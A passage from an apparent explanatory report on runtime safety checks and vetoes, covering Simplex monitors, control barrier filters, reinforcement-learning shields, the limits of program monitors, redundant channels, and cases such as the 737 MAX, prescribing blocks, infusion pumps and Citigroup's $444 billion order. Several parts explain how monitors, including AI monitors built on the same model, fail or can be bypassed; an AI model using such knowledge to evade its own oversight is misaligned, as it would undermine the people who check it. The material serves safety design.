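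The checker also needs protection from the software it checks. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), the neural network runs under an ordinary operating system such as Linux, while the monitor and backup controller run in a separate compartment of the same chip. A small program underneath, called a *hypervisor*, keeps the two apart so that an attacker who takes over the network's side cannot reach the monitor. The backup controller can also step in when the network responds late, since neural networks often take an unpredictable time to respond. Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and found that switching to the backup controller prevented failures caused by the neural network.

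### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A Simplex switch is abrupt, because it either leaves the command alone or replaces it completely. Another family of filters adjusts the command just enough to keep the system safe. Such a filter needs a measure of how much room is left, $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the car, $h = d - v^2/12$, the distance that would remain after a full stop. The filter then solves this problem many times a second:

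$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

The filter picks the command closest to what the main controller proposed ($u_{\text{des}}$) from those that the machine can physically carry out ($U$) and that don't shrink the margin too fast. The inequality that sets this limit is the *control barrier condition*. In it, $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\alpha$ is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, but not at all at the edge of the safe set, so the system cannot leave the set. A function $h$ for which some available command always meets the condition is a *control barrier function*.

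For the car, let $u$ be the acceleration, so that braking is negative, and let $\alpha(h) = kh$. The margin then changes at the rate $-v - vu/6$, and the condition becomes an upper limit on acceleration:

$$u \le -6 + \frac{6kh}{v}$$

The constant $k$ sets how early the filter intervenes. The table gives the limit at each distance for a car still travelling at 20 m/s, again ignoring delay.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin $h$ | Limit on acceleration, $k = 1$ | Limit on acceleration, $k = 0.5$ |
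|---|---|---|---|
| 73.3 m | 40 m | no practical limit | 0 (may not speed up) |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 (may not speed up) | −3 m/s² |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² | −4.5 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

A smaller $k$ gives a smoother ride, but the filter interferes earlier and more often. Full braking always satisfies the condition inside the safe set, so the filter always has at least one permitted command there.

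The example again shows why the filter must guard the safe set. If the margin were the plain distance $d$, $u$ would drop out of the inequality and the filter would have nothing to adjust, because the distance shrinks at the rate $v$ whatever the accelerator or brake is doing at that instant.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earn more. On a real robot, some of the actions it tries cause damage. Designers can deduct reward for dangerous actions, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that the right size of penalty is hard to choose, and that a penalty does not guarantee safe behaviour once the robot is in use. A *shield* is a safety filter between the learner and the world that lets the learner explore only safe actions. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018)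 describes shields that a program builds automatically from a formal safety rule.

Suppose a warehouse robot must never run flat away from its charger, and each time step uses one unit of battery whether or not the robot moves. The constraint set excludes only states in which the battery is empty and the robot is away from the charger. To find the safe set, the program first removes every state from which all possible actions lead to an excluded state, such as having one unit left when the charger is two moves away. It then removes the states from which every action leads to a state it has just removed, such as having two units left when the charger is three moves away. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. In the remaining states, which form the safe set, the robot has at least as many units of battery as moves to the charger. The shield blocks any action that would leave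 that set.

With a shield, a neural controller can be trained directly on a physical machine, which Nesti and colleagues list among the benefits of their design. But the shield also complicates training. If it replaces a bad action and the controller receives the reward for the replacement, the controller may never learn that its own choice was dangerous, and it will then always depend on the shield. Hobbs and colleagues say researchers are still working out the right way to include a filter in training.

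### What a monitor can enforce

For a car or a robot, the filter only has to test the present state and the next one, but rules for computer programs often concern a whole sequence of actions. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this rule with a single bit of memory that records whether the program has read a file. The monitor halts the program if it tries to send a message after that.

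Schneider proved that any monitor that works by watching a program and halting it can enforce only *safety properties*, rules of the form "nothing bad ever happens". A run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite point, and nothing the program does later can undo the violation. The monitor can therefore halt the program just before that point.

The monitor cannot enforce a rule that something good eventually happens, which computer scientists call a *liveness property*. The good thing might always happen at the next step, so the program has never definitely broken the rule while it is still running, and halting it would prevent the good thing from happening. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer pays a company for a service. A monitor can prevent the company's program from doing anything else until it has served the customer, but it cannot make the program serve the customer,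 because the program may stop.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studied monitors that can enforce more rules because they can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while making it appear to the program that they were carried out, then release them once the series becomes acceptable. It can therefore enforce the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. If the program never performs the audit, the monitor never releases the actions, and the rule holds only because no actions were carried out.

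This kind of monitor still cannot enforce some liveness rules, such as the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens, if the program can have two or more open at once. The program could always open another resource before closing the last one, so the monitor would never reach a point where all of them were closed. Real monitors also have limited memory. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), which applies these ideas to the computers that run industrial machinery, notes that a monitor of this kind with a finite number of internal states can enforce only some of the rules that a finite-state machine can recognise.

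Holding an action back also works only if nobody outside needs to see it yet. A monitor cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it, as Ligatti and colleagues point out. Later work therefore separates actions by how much control the monitor has over them. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) divides them further, since a monitor may be able to insert an action but not block it, or the reverse.

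Schneider shows that a monitor can't enforce a limit on how many seconds a user may wait, even though the limit is a safety property, because halting the program does not stop the clock. It can enforce the limit if the wait is measured in program steps. Similarly, halting the program that drives a car at 20 m/s does not stop the car. A filter for a vehicle therefore needs a backup command as well as the ability to block commands, and it has to act while the backup can still work.

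### When the check cannot see the danger

The argument at the start of this section depends on the filter having accurate information about the system's state. A self-driving car has to infer that state from its sensors, usually with a neural network. If the network misses an obstacle, a filter that relies on the same network will miss it too.

*Perception Simplex*, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, therefore gives the checker its own way of finding obstacles. It uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a geometric method simple enough to analyse. The analysis shows that the method will always detect obstacles above a minimum height, which increases with distance. This guarantee limits how fast the car may go. If the method is guaranteed to detect a given obstacle only within 35.3 metres, the car in the braking example may not exceed 20 m/s.

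This checker is safe but overcautious. It cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, and it stops the car for anything dangerous. Bansal and colleagues' new design, *Synergistic Simplex*, lets the checker use the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. If the obstacle is in the next lane, the car releases the accelerator but does not brake.

They ran each design ten times in each of two simulated driving situations. In both, the neural driver failed to detect a stationary obstacle.

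| | Obstacle in the car's own lane | Obstacle in the next lane | Average time of finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural driver alone | Collided in all 10 runs | Finished 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, finished 0 of 10 | No collisions, finished 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, finished 0 of 10 | No collisions, finished 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The ten collisions don't measure how often neural drivers miss obstacles, because the researchers produced the fault on purpose by recording the driver's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle in the way. The failure to finish in the first situation is also partly an artefact, because each run ended once the car had braked to a halt. The more informative result is the rise from one finished run to seven in the second situation, with no collisions in either case. The old checker's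 false vetoes had been stopping the car for obstacles it would have passed safely.

In the new design, the checker can also report the position of an obstacle that the main controller has missed. The main controller then proposes a new route, which the checker checks. The neural driver in the first simulator could not accept such reports, so Bansal and colleagues tested this part separately in another simulator, with a different driver. In runs with an obstacle in its lane, the car finished 29 of 39. It finished when the planner happened to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the checker would brake.

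Safety standards normally forbid a verified checker from using an unverified network's output. Bansal and colleagues prove that doing so preserves the original guarantee if the output and the function being checked do not depend on each other. Lane detection meets this condition because the system finds lanes and obstacles in separate branches. An earlier processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector would not meet it, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and its checker.

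The proof covers cases where only obstacle detection fails. But both branches use the same sensors, and a common cause could plausibly disable both. In that case, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex. If every fault had a 50% chance of spreading to the next component, the chance of a system failure would be 50% with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with no checker. Both designs also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still, or at least do not approach, so the guarantee does not cover pedestrians or crossing traffic.

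*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) considers machines that use large general-purpose AI models to interpret their surroundings. It proposes that these models help build an explicit map of objects and their relations rather than control the machine directly, and that a Simplex layer guard the actions that follow. Any errors in perception carry over into the map, so Zheng and colleagues want each component to output "unknown" when its result is uncertain, instead of passing on a guess that the checker will treat as fact.

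### Wrong models, nowhere safe to stop, and rules nobody can write

A filter also has to predict what a command will do, and its model may be wrong. Suppose rain has reduced the car's braking from 6 m/s² to 4 m/s², but the filter still uses the old value. The car now needs 50 metres to stop, while the filter calculates 33.3 metres. If the brakes take hold 33.3 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at 11.5 m/s, or about 42 km/h.

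Engineers can allow for such errors by setting bounds on them and requiring the barrier condition to hold for every case within those bounds. The guarantee then holds under any disturbance the designer foresaw, but the filter must always allow for the worst one. A car that always assumes it can brake at only 4 m/s² will brake 16.7 metres earlier than it needs to on a dry road.

The car can also make itself safe simply by stopping. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its filter needs some other safe condition that it can maintain. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that look for a *loiter circle*, a closed path clear of terrain and other traffic that the aircraft can fly round repeatedly. A spacecraft can use a safe orbit in the same way. Even the slightest disturbance pushes the craft off these paths, so the backup controller has to keep steering it back. An aircraft can also circle only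 until it runs out of fuel, so "for ever" in the definition of the safe set means long enough for somebody to find a better solution.

Stopping is not always safe, even for a car. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway to avoid an obstacle may be hit from behind. Two dangers can also sometimes require different responses. One experimental aircraft system responds to the most urgent danger first, so it might climb to avoid the ground and cross the boundary of an area it was supposed to stay inside. If a system leaves its safe set, the guarantee no longer holds, and the filter can only try to limit the damage.

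Finally, someone has to define harm in a form that a program can test. Distance and speed are easy to express this way. Even a simple rule like "send no messages after reading a file" is harder, because the designer must list every way the program could send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", as Schneider puts it. A monitor cannot check other rules by watching a single run. For example, whether a message leaks a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, but the monitor observes only the actual output.

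Many harms people worry about with AI, such as misleading advice or unfair treatment, have no agreed formula that could serve as $h(x)$. Developers can use a second AI model to judge such cases, but that model is as hard to verify as the system it checks.

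## What happens when a veto blocks the wrong action or can be clicked past?

Most checks rely on incomplete evidence, so they let some harmful actions through (missed vetoes) and stop some harmless ones (false vetoes). Making a check stricter reduces missed vetoes but produces more false ones. People who meet too many false vetoes look for ways around the check, and they can click past a soft block.

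### How likely must harm be before a block is worthwhile?

Let $p$ be the probability that an action will cause harm, $H$ the harm that blocking it would prevent, and $C$ the cost of a false veto, including any benefit that the blocked action would have brought. Blocking the action is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C$. The expected cost of letting it through is $pH$. Blocking is cheaper when

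$$pH > (1-p)C, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose a false veto wastes $100 of somebody's time, and a harmful action would destroy data worth $1 million. The check should block any action whose probability of harm is above 100/1,000,100, or about 1 in 10,000. That includes an action that is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

A check can be worth having even if nearly all its vetoes are false. Suppose 100 of a million actions are harmful, and a check stops 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. If each harmful action would do $1 million of damage and each false veto costs about $100, the check prevents $99 million of harm at a cost of about $1 million. But it makes 9,999 false vetoes and only 99 correct ones, so a person who assumes that any given veto is a mistake will be right about 99% of the time. If they override every veto on that assumption, they will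 let through 99 harmful actions that the check had stopped, each doing $1 million of damage.

The threshold rises when harm is easier to reverse. If restoring the data would cost only $1,000, the check should block once the probability of harm reaches about 9%. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions raises the threshold by making most mistaken deletions easy to undo. If a false veto does as much damage as the harm it would prevent, the threshold is 50%.

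The formula is hard to apply because few checks can accurately estimate a probability as small as 1 in 10,000. It also treats each block separately, although every false veto makes people a little more likely to ignore the check or switch it off. That harm is hard to put in dollars, but the designers of Auto GCAS took it seriously enough to rank staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions.

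### What a second or third channel adds

A check can also miss a harmful action because it has broken without anyone noticing. Engineers guard against this with several channels and a voting rule, as in a reactor's protection system. A "one out of two" rule blocks the action if either of two channels signals a block, while a "two out of two" rule requires both.

*Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, derives standard formulas for *low-demand* systems, which have to act less than once a year. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test, and $\tau$ the time between tests. At time $t$ after a test, the probability that a channel has failed is about $\lambda t$, which averages $\lambda\tau/2$ over the interval. The probability that two channels have both failed is about $(\lambda t)^2$, which averages $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$.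 A two-out-of-three system fails when both channels in any of its three pairs have failed, so its average probability of failure is about three times as large, or $(\lambda\tau)^2$.

Suppose each channel has 0.02 dangerous failures a year, or one every 50 years, and engineers test all the channels once a year. The table gives the chance that the system fails to block when it has to. The fourth column assumes that 10% of failures disable every channel at once.

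| Channels that must call for a block | Formula for independent channels | Independent failures only | With a 10% common-cause share | Does one channel's false alarm cause a block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | $\lambda\tau/2$ | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Yes |
| 1 out of 2 | $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$ | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 900 | Yes |
| 2 out of 2 | $\lambda\tau$ | 1 in 50 | 1 in 53 | No |
| 1 out of 3 | $(\lambda\tau)^3/4$ | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
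| 2 out of 3 | $(\lambda\tau)^2$ | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 755 | No |

If either channel can block, adding a second makes the system 75 times less likely to fail to block when it should, but roughly doubles the number of false vetoes. If both must agree, a false alarm from one channel blocks nothing, but the system is twice as likely to fail as a single channel. Requiring two out of three channels to agree is a popular compromise because it tolerates one false alarm or one dead channel.

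The gains shrink once failures can have a common cause, as at Salem, where the same poor maintenance disabled both breakers. Lundteigen and Rausand treat the shared failures as one extra component that the whole system depends on. If a fraction $\beta$ of failures is shared, this adds $\beta\lambda\tau/2$ to the chance of failure, however many channels there are. Here that is 0.1 × 0.02 / 2, or 1 in 1,000. Shared failures then make up 76% of the total for two out of three, 90% for one out of two and more than 99% for one out of three. Going from one out of two to one out of three cut the risk 67-fold when failures were independent, but it cuts the risk by only about 10% when the common cause is included.

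However, a shared cause does not always disable every channel. *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a refinement from the Norwegian oil and gas industry that halves the common-cause term for a one-out-of-three system and doubles it for a two-out-of-three system, which fails as soon as any two channels do. The common-cause term still dominates in both systems.

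If two AI monitors are built on the same model, a large share of their failures are likely to have a common cause, since an action that misleads one will often mislead the other. Adding a third copy would then do little. A simpler check that works differently could help much more, even if it is less accurate on its own.

These formulas assume that repairs take no time. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the international standard's fuller versions, which include repair time and failures that the equipment detects itself. Repair can matter more than hidden failures. If operators disconnect both channels of the one-out-of-two system for a month whenever either one fails, and keep the plant running, this adds about 1 in 300 to the chance of failure by Lundteigen and Rausand's formula. That is 25 times the original figure for independent failures. Regular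 tests also don't catch every problem, since a fire detector in the wrong place can pass them all and still miss a fire.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the harm a false intervention can do. Like Auto GCAS, its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) issued its own commands. When a sensor reported a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. One faulty sensor could trigger this, and pilots struggled to counter it.

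According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, MCAS was meant to make the MAX's control column feel heavier in some unusual manoeuvres. FAA rules require the column to feel heavy enough as an aircraft approaches a stall, and the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the column feel too light in those manoeuvres.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a wrong reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with electric switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabiliser further, regardless of its current position, and after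 several commands the pilots could no longer compensate with the control column alone.

A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor. The aircraft's electronics could detect a broken circuit, but this sensor was sending a normal signal with the wrong value. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault, and the cockpit display was supposed to warn when they disagreed. But the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator.

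The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had encountered the same fault, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA took this as evidence that an average crew could handle the fault. After the first crash, it ordered airlines to follow a revised emergency procedure, but left MCAS in service while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later.

Boeing's redesign keeps MCAS off if the sensor readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it must leave the pilots enough control column movement to fly the aircraft. The FAA also now requires that safety after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

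The new rule works like a two-out-of-two vote, so a fault in either sensor can leave MCAS unavailable. This is the right trade-off because losing MCAS makes the control column feel too light in manoeuvres that airliners rarely make, while a wrong activation can destroy the aircraft. The harm from a wrong activation, $C$, is much larger than the harm from a missed one, $H$, so the threshold for activation is close to certainty. The original design nevertheless activated MCAS on a single sensor reading.

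### A nearly hard block on a prescription

A check that can only block actions can still endanger someone who needs the blocked action. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tested this with the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed, but doctors see so many computer warnings that they often ignore them.

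The trial ran at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007 and randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In one group, ordering both drugs triggered what the researchers called a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, this blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed the combination. The other group kept the existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened.

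The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the nearly hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) with the usual practice. But the university's review board ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. None came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

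At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired response, so the block changed roughly 85 more orders, or about 21 for each known delay. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of those patients would have bled and how badly. The main result measures changed orders rather than bleeds, and it includes as successes any cases in which a clinician rightly wanted both drugs but gave up. About 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals receive both drugs, and some of them, including some with HIV, need both.

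Research on prescribing alerts often has the same gap. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Only 11 reported what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the studies were also weak. For example, only two of the 13 randomised trials clearly concealed which group the next participant would join.

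### Hard and soft limits on infusion pumps

Hospitals use both hard and soft blocks on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a programmed rate. A *drug library* in the pump stores limits for each drug. A clinician can override a soft limit by confirming the dose, but a hard limit stops the infusion until the clinician changes the dose or stops using the library.

In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026), Souza, Mourad and colleagues at the medical-equipment company Baxter analysed 13.7 million infusions recorded at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020. For every 100 infusions that used the pumps' drug library, the pumps gave about 33 alerts: 2.5 for hard limits, 10.6 for soft limits and 20.3 for a sudden change in the rate. Clinicians overrode 92.9% of the soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of the rate-change alerts, or 96.4% of all the alerts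 they could override.

Hard limits made up less than a tenth of alerts but produced 68% of the cases in which an alert led to reprogramming. This comparison favors hard limits because the study counts every hard-limit alert as a "good catch". Souza and colleagues could not determine whether the original dose would have harmed anyone. Many of the overrides were probably correct, since clinicians often change a dose in steps and expect the alert. But they may confirm a mistyped dose just as quickly.

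Clinicians can also get round the hard limits by running a pump in *basic mode*, without the library. They did this for about 4% of the infusions that Souza and colleagues studied, but for 34% of those in five intensive care units in Bogotá in 2023, the first year that the hospital monitored its library in this way. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,995 overrides and 5,589 hard-limit blocks among 35,738 infusions there.

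Some of those blocks almost certainly prevented serious errors. The limit for the sedative midazolam was 15 milligrams an hour, and somebody tried to program 200. For noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, the limit was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the blocked attempts ranged from 0.9 to 280. The attempt at 280, 350 times the limit, was surely a slip, but 0.9 could have been a deliberate choice for a very sick patient. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues present the blocks as prevented errors, but we can't tell from a count of blocks how many were slips and how many were deliberate choices.

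### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the order through a series of checks, some of which worked.

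It was a public holiday in Britain, and a spreadsheet tool that traders could use to build such orders was unavailable. At 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into the order-entry system, which had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each of which was worth more than $7,600. The system then created a basket of orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries.

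The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. The data feed behind it was down, so the system used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader saw the expected figure and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 concerned hard blocks and the rest soft blocks. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, but because market data was missing, its warning read "Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" means the basket's total value). The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom to see it. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them.

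The hard blocks stopped any order for a single stock worth more than $2 billion or involving more than 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second window then showed the total value of the other 291 orders, about $196 billion, and required final confirmation, which the trader gave by clicking "OK".

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
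| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the trading system after the trader clicked "OK" | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The regulators' figures differ because they treat seven orders, worth $7 billion, differently. The trading system refused these orders because of missing data and closed markets. According to the PRA's notice, $196 billion of orders reached the trading system. According to the FCA's (2024) summary, controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through. Counting the seven orders as blocked raises the blocked total from $248 billion to $255 billion and lowers the remainder from $196 billion to $189 billion. The last two rows of the table also fall $1.4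 billion short of the $189 billion above them. That is exactly the value of the shares sold, so the final figure probably leaves out what had already been traded, although the FCA does not explain the gap.

The trading program limited the damage by dividing each order into small pieces to sell over the day. Four automatic controls suspended orders during trading. One of them, which suspended a stock if its price had moved 15% since the order arrived, caught only eight orders. Staff had raised that limit from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

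People were also supposed to be watching. The system sent 284 alerts about unusually large orders to a monitoring desk, but the usual team was on leave. The team covering for it was busy phoning around the firm to find out why the market was falling, and did not pass the alerts on. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team emailed a warning at 09:31.

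By then the trader had found the error. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk report, expecting a positive position of about $1.1 billion, and saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing fast. The trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, after several attempts. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the start of trading.

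A hard block on a basket's total value would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London. Another hard block, on orders that were large relative to a stock's usual trading volume, applied to orders sent straight to an exchange but not to those sent through the trading program. PocketOS lost its data because of the same kind of gap in coverage.

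The PRA had criticised Citigroup's controls repeatedly since 2018, and in August 2020 the firm's own auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. Eleven days after the trade, Citigroup had a hard block in London on baskets above $4 billion. It also lowered the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000 for breaching rules that include a duty to have effective trading controls. The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, puts the total at £61.6 million. Without a 30% discount for settling, it would have been about £88 million. The fines were for the missing and badly set blocks that let one typing mistake reach markets in 13 countries. The TRADE's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty* quotes Citigroup as attributing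 the case to "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes", which is accurate about the trader but omits the control failures.

### Hard, soft, or hard with an independent release

A hard block works best at a limit that legitimate actions almost never cross. Citigroup's London desk had little reason to sell $4 billion of shares in one basket, and no patient needs 350 times the maximum dose of noradrenaline. False vetoes are rare at such limits, so people have less reason to look for a way around the block. The block still has to cover every route to the action, and the hard limits on the Bogotá pumps did not.

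Soft blocks make sense when the person warned may know something the check does not take into account, and when a mistake would be small or easy to reverse. They need to be rare enough for people to read them. Better wording helps less than one might hope. Citigroup's first window was badly designed, but the second showed the $196 billion total to the trader, who still clicked "OK". A soft block should therefore not be the last protection against severe harm.

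Some actions are dangerous but occasionally necessary, like prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic. A *hard block with an independent release* suits these cases. The person who proposed the action cannot override the block, but somebody else can. Citigroup's suspensions worked this way. They had a consent default, meaning that an order stayed suspended until a monitoring desk released it. On the morning of the trade, the desk acted on none of its alerts, but the suspensions still held back $163 billion. The 284 alerts about large orders went to the same desk. They had an exception default, meaning that the orders went ahead unless somebody objected, and nobody did.

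A release also makes a stricter check worthwhile. Suppose that wrongly refusing an urgent payment costs $10,000 if the refusal is final, but only $100 if a colleague can release it within minutes. If a fraudulent payment would cost $1 million, the probability of fraud that justifies a block falls from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. This only works if the colleague is available, can see why the check blocked the payment, and sometimes says no. If the colleague releases everything, the check is just a slower soft block. A colleague who takes all day to answer could delay a patient's treatment, as the nearly hard stop did.

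When an automatic system has to act within seconds, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX, there is no time to ask a person first. Its designers can instead require sensors to agree before it acts and limit how much a wrong intervention can do. Boeing eventually made both changes to MCAS.

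## How well do people use a veto over automated decisions?

Like a hard block with an independent release, many safety arrangements for automated systems depend on a person's judgement. The machine proposes an action, and a person is supposed to reject it when the machine is wrong. People do this well in some settings and very badly in others, and much of the difference comes from how the veto is set up.

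### What silence means

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles when they set out a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use. In shortened form:

1. The person does the whole job and hands it to the computer only to carry out.
2. The computer sets out the options.
3. The computer also suggests an option, which the person may ignore.
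4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out *if the person approves*.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person *in plenty of time to stop it*.
7. The computer does the whole job and reports afterwards.
8. The computer reports afterwards only if the person asks.
9. The computer reports afterwards only if its program calls for a report.
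10. The computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

The only difference between levels 5 and 6 is that the system needs the person's approval to act at level 5, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action. From level 7 onwards, the person cannot veto individual actions. When Sheridan revised the scale with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000, they changed "plenty of time" at level 6 to "a restricted time to veto", which is closer to what operators of fast systems get.

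Requiring a person's approval before the system acts, as level 5 does, protects against someone who is absent or distracted, but not against someone who approves everything out of habit. With habitual approval, every action goes ahead, just as it would at level 6 if the person never used the veto.

### Vetoes designed for people

The strictest human vetoes apply to nuclear weapons. A 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction, since superseded, describes the Two-Person Concept, which is meant to prevent anyone acting alone from performing an incorrect or unauthorised procedure on a weapon. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present. An older U.S. Air Force version of the rule requires team members to know the task's safety requirements and to be able to detect an incorrect act promptly.

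Two officers had to turn their keys in unison to launch Minuteman missiles. The National Park Service, which preserves one of the launch sites, explains that the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The launch also needed a second vote from another launch centre or an airborne command post. An officer who doubted that a launch was authorised could withhold the crew's vote by not turning the key, without having to persuade anyone or even speak.

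The veto held by a missile launch crew is deliberately narrow. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, several launch centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch, so a single crew can neither start a launch nor prevent one. Requiring a second key also offers little protection against an authentic but mistaken order, since both officers act on the same order.

Each station polled before a rocket launch has a stronger power, because a single "no-go" holds the launch. But the controller polls only certain people, and they can act only on the doubts they hear about. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C) because cold could stiffen the rubber seals. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew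 it over their engineers' objections. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition. The meeting had also in effect replaced a consent default with an exception default. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said that it had required them to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe.

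On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who sees a problem can pull a cord. Usually, the pull lights a signal and calls a team leader, and that section of the line stops unless the leader clears the problem before the car reaches a fixed point. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the cord more strongly, as a power to stop the whole factory without punishment. A Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant in the early 1990s found that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. Because pulls are routine and a false alarm causes little disruption, workers don't need to be certain or especially brave to use the cord.

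### A doubt without a veto

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s were on the same runway in fog at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife. The captain of the KLM aircraft, one of the airline's most senior instructors, began to open the throttles. His first officer said they did not yet have clearance from air traffic control, and the captain stopped and told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them a route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off, and the captain began the take-off anyway.

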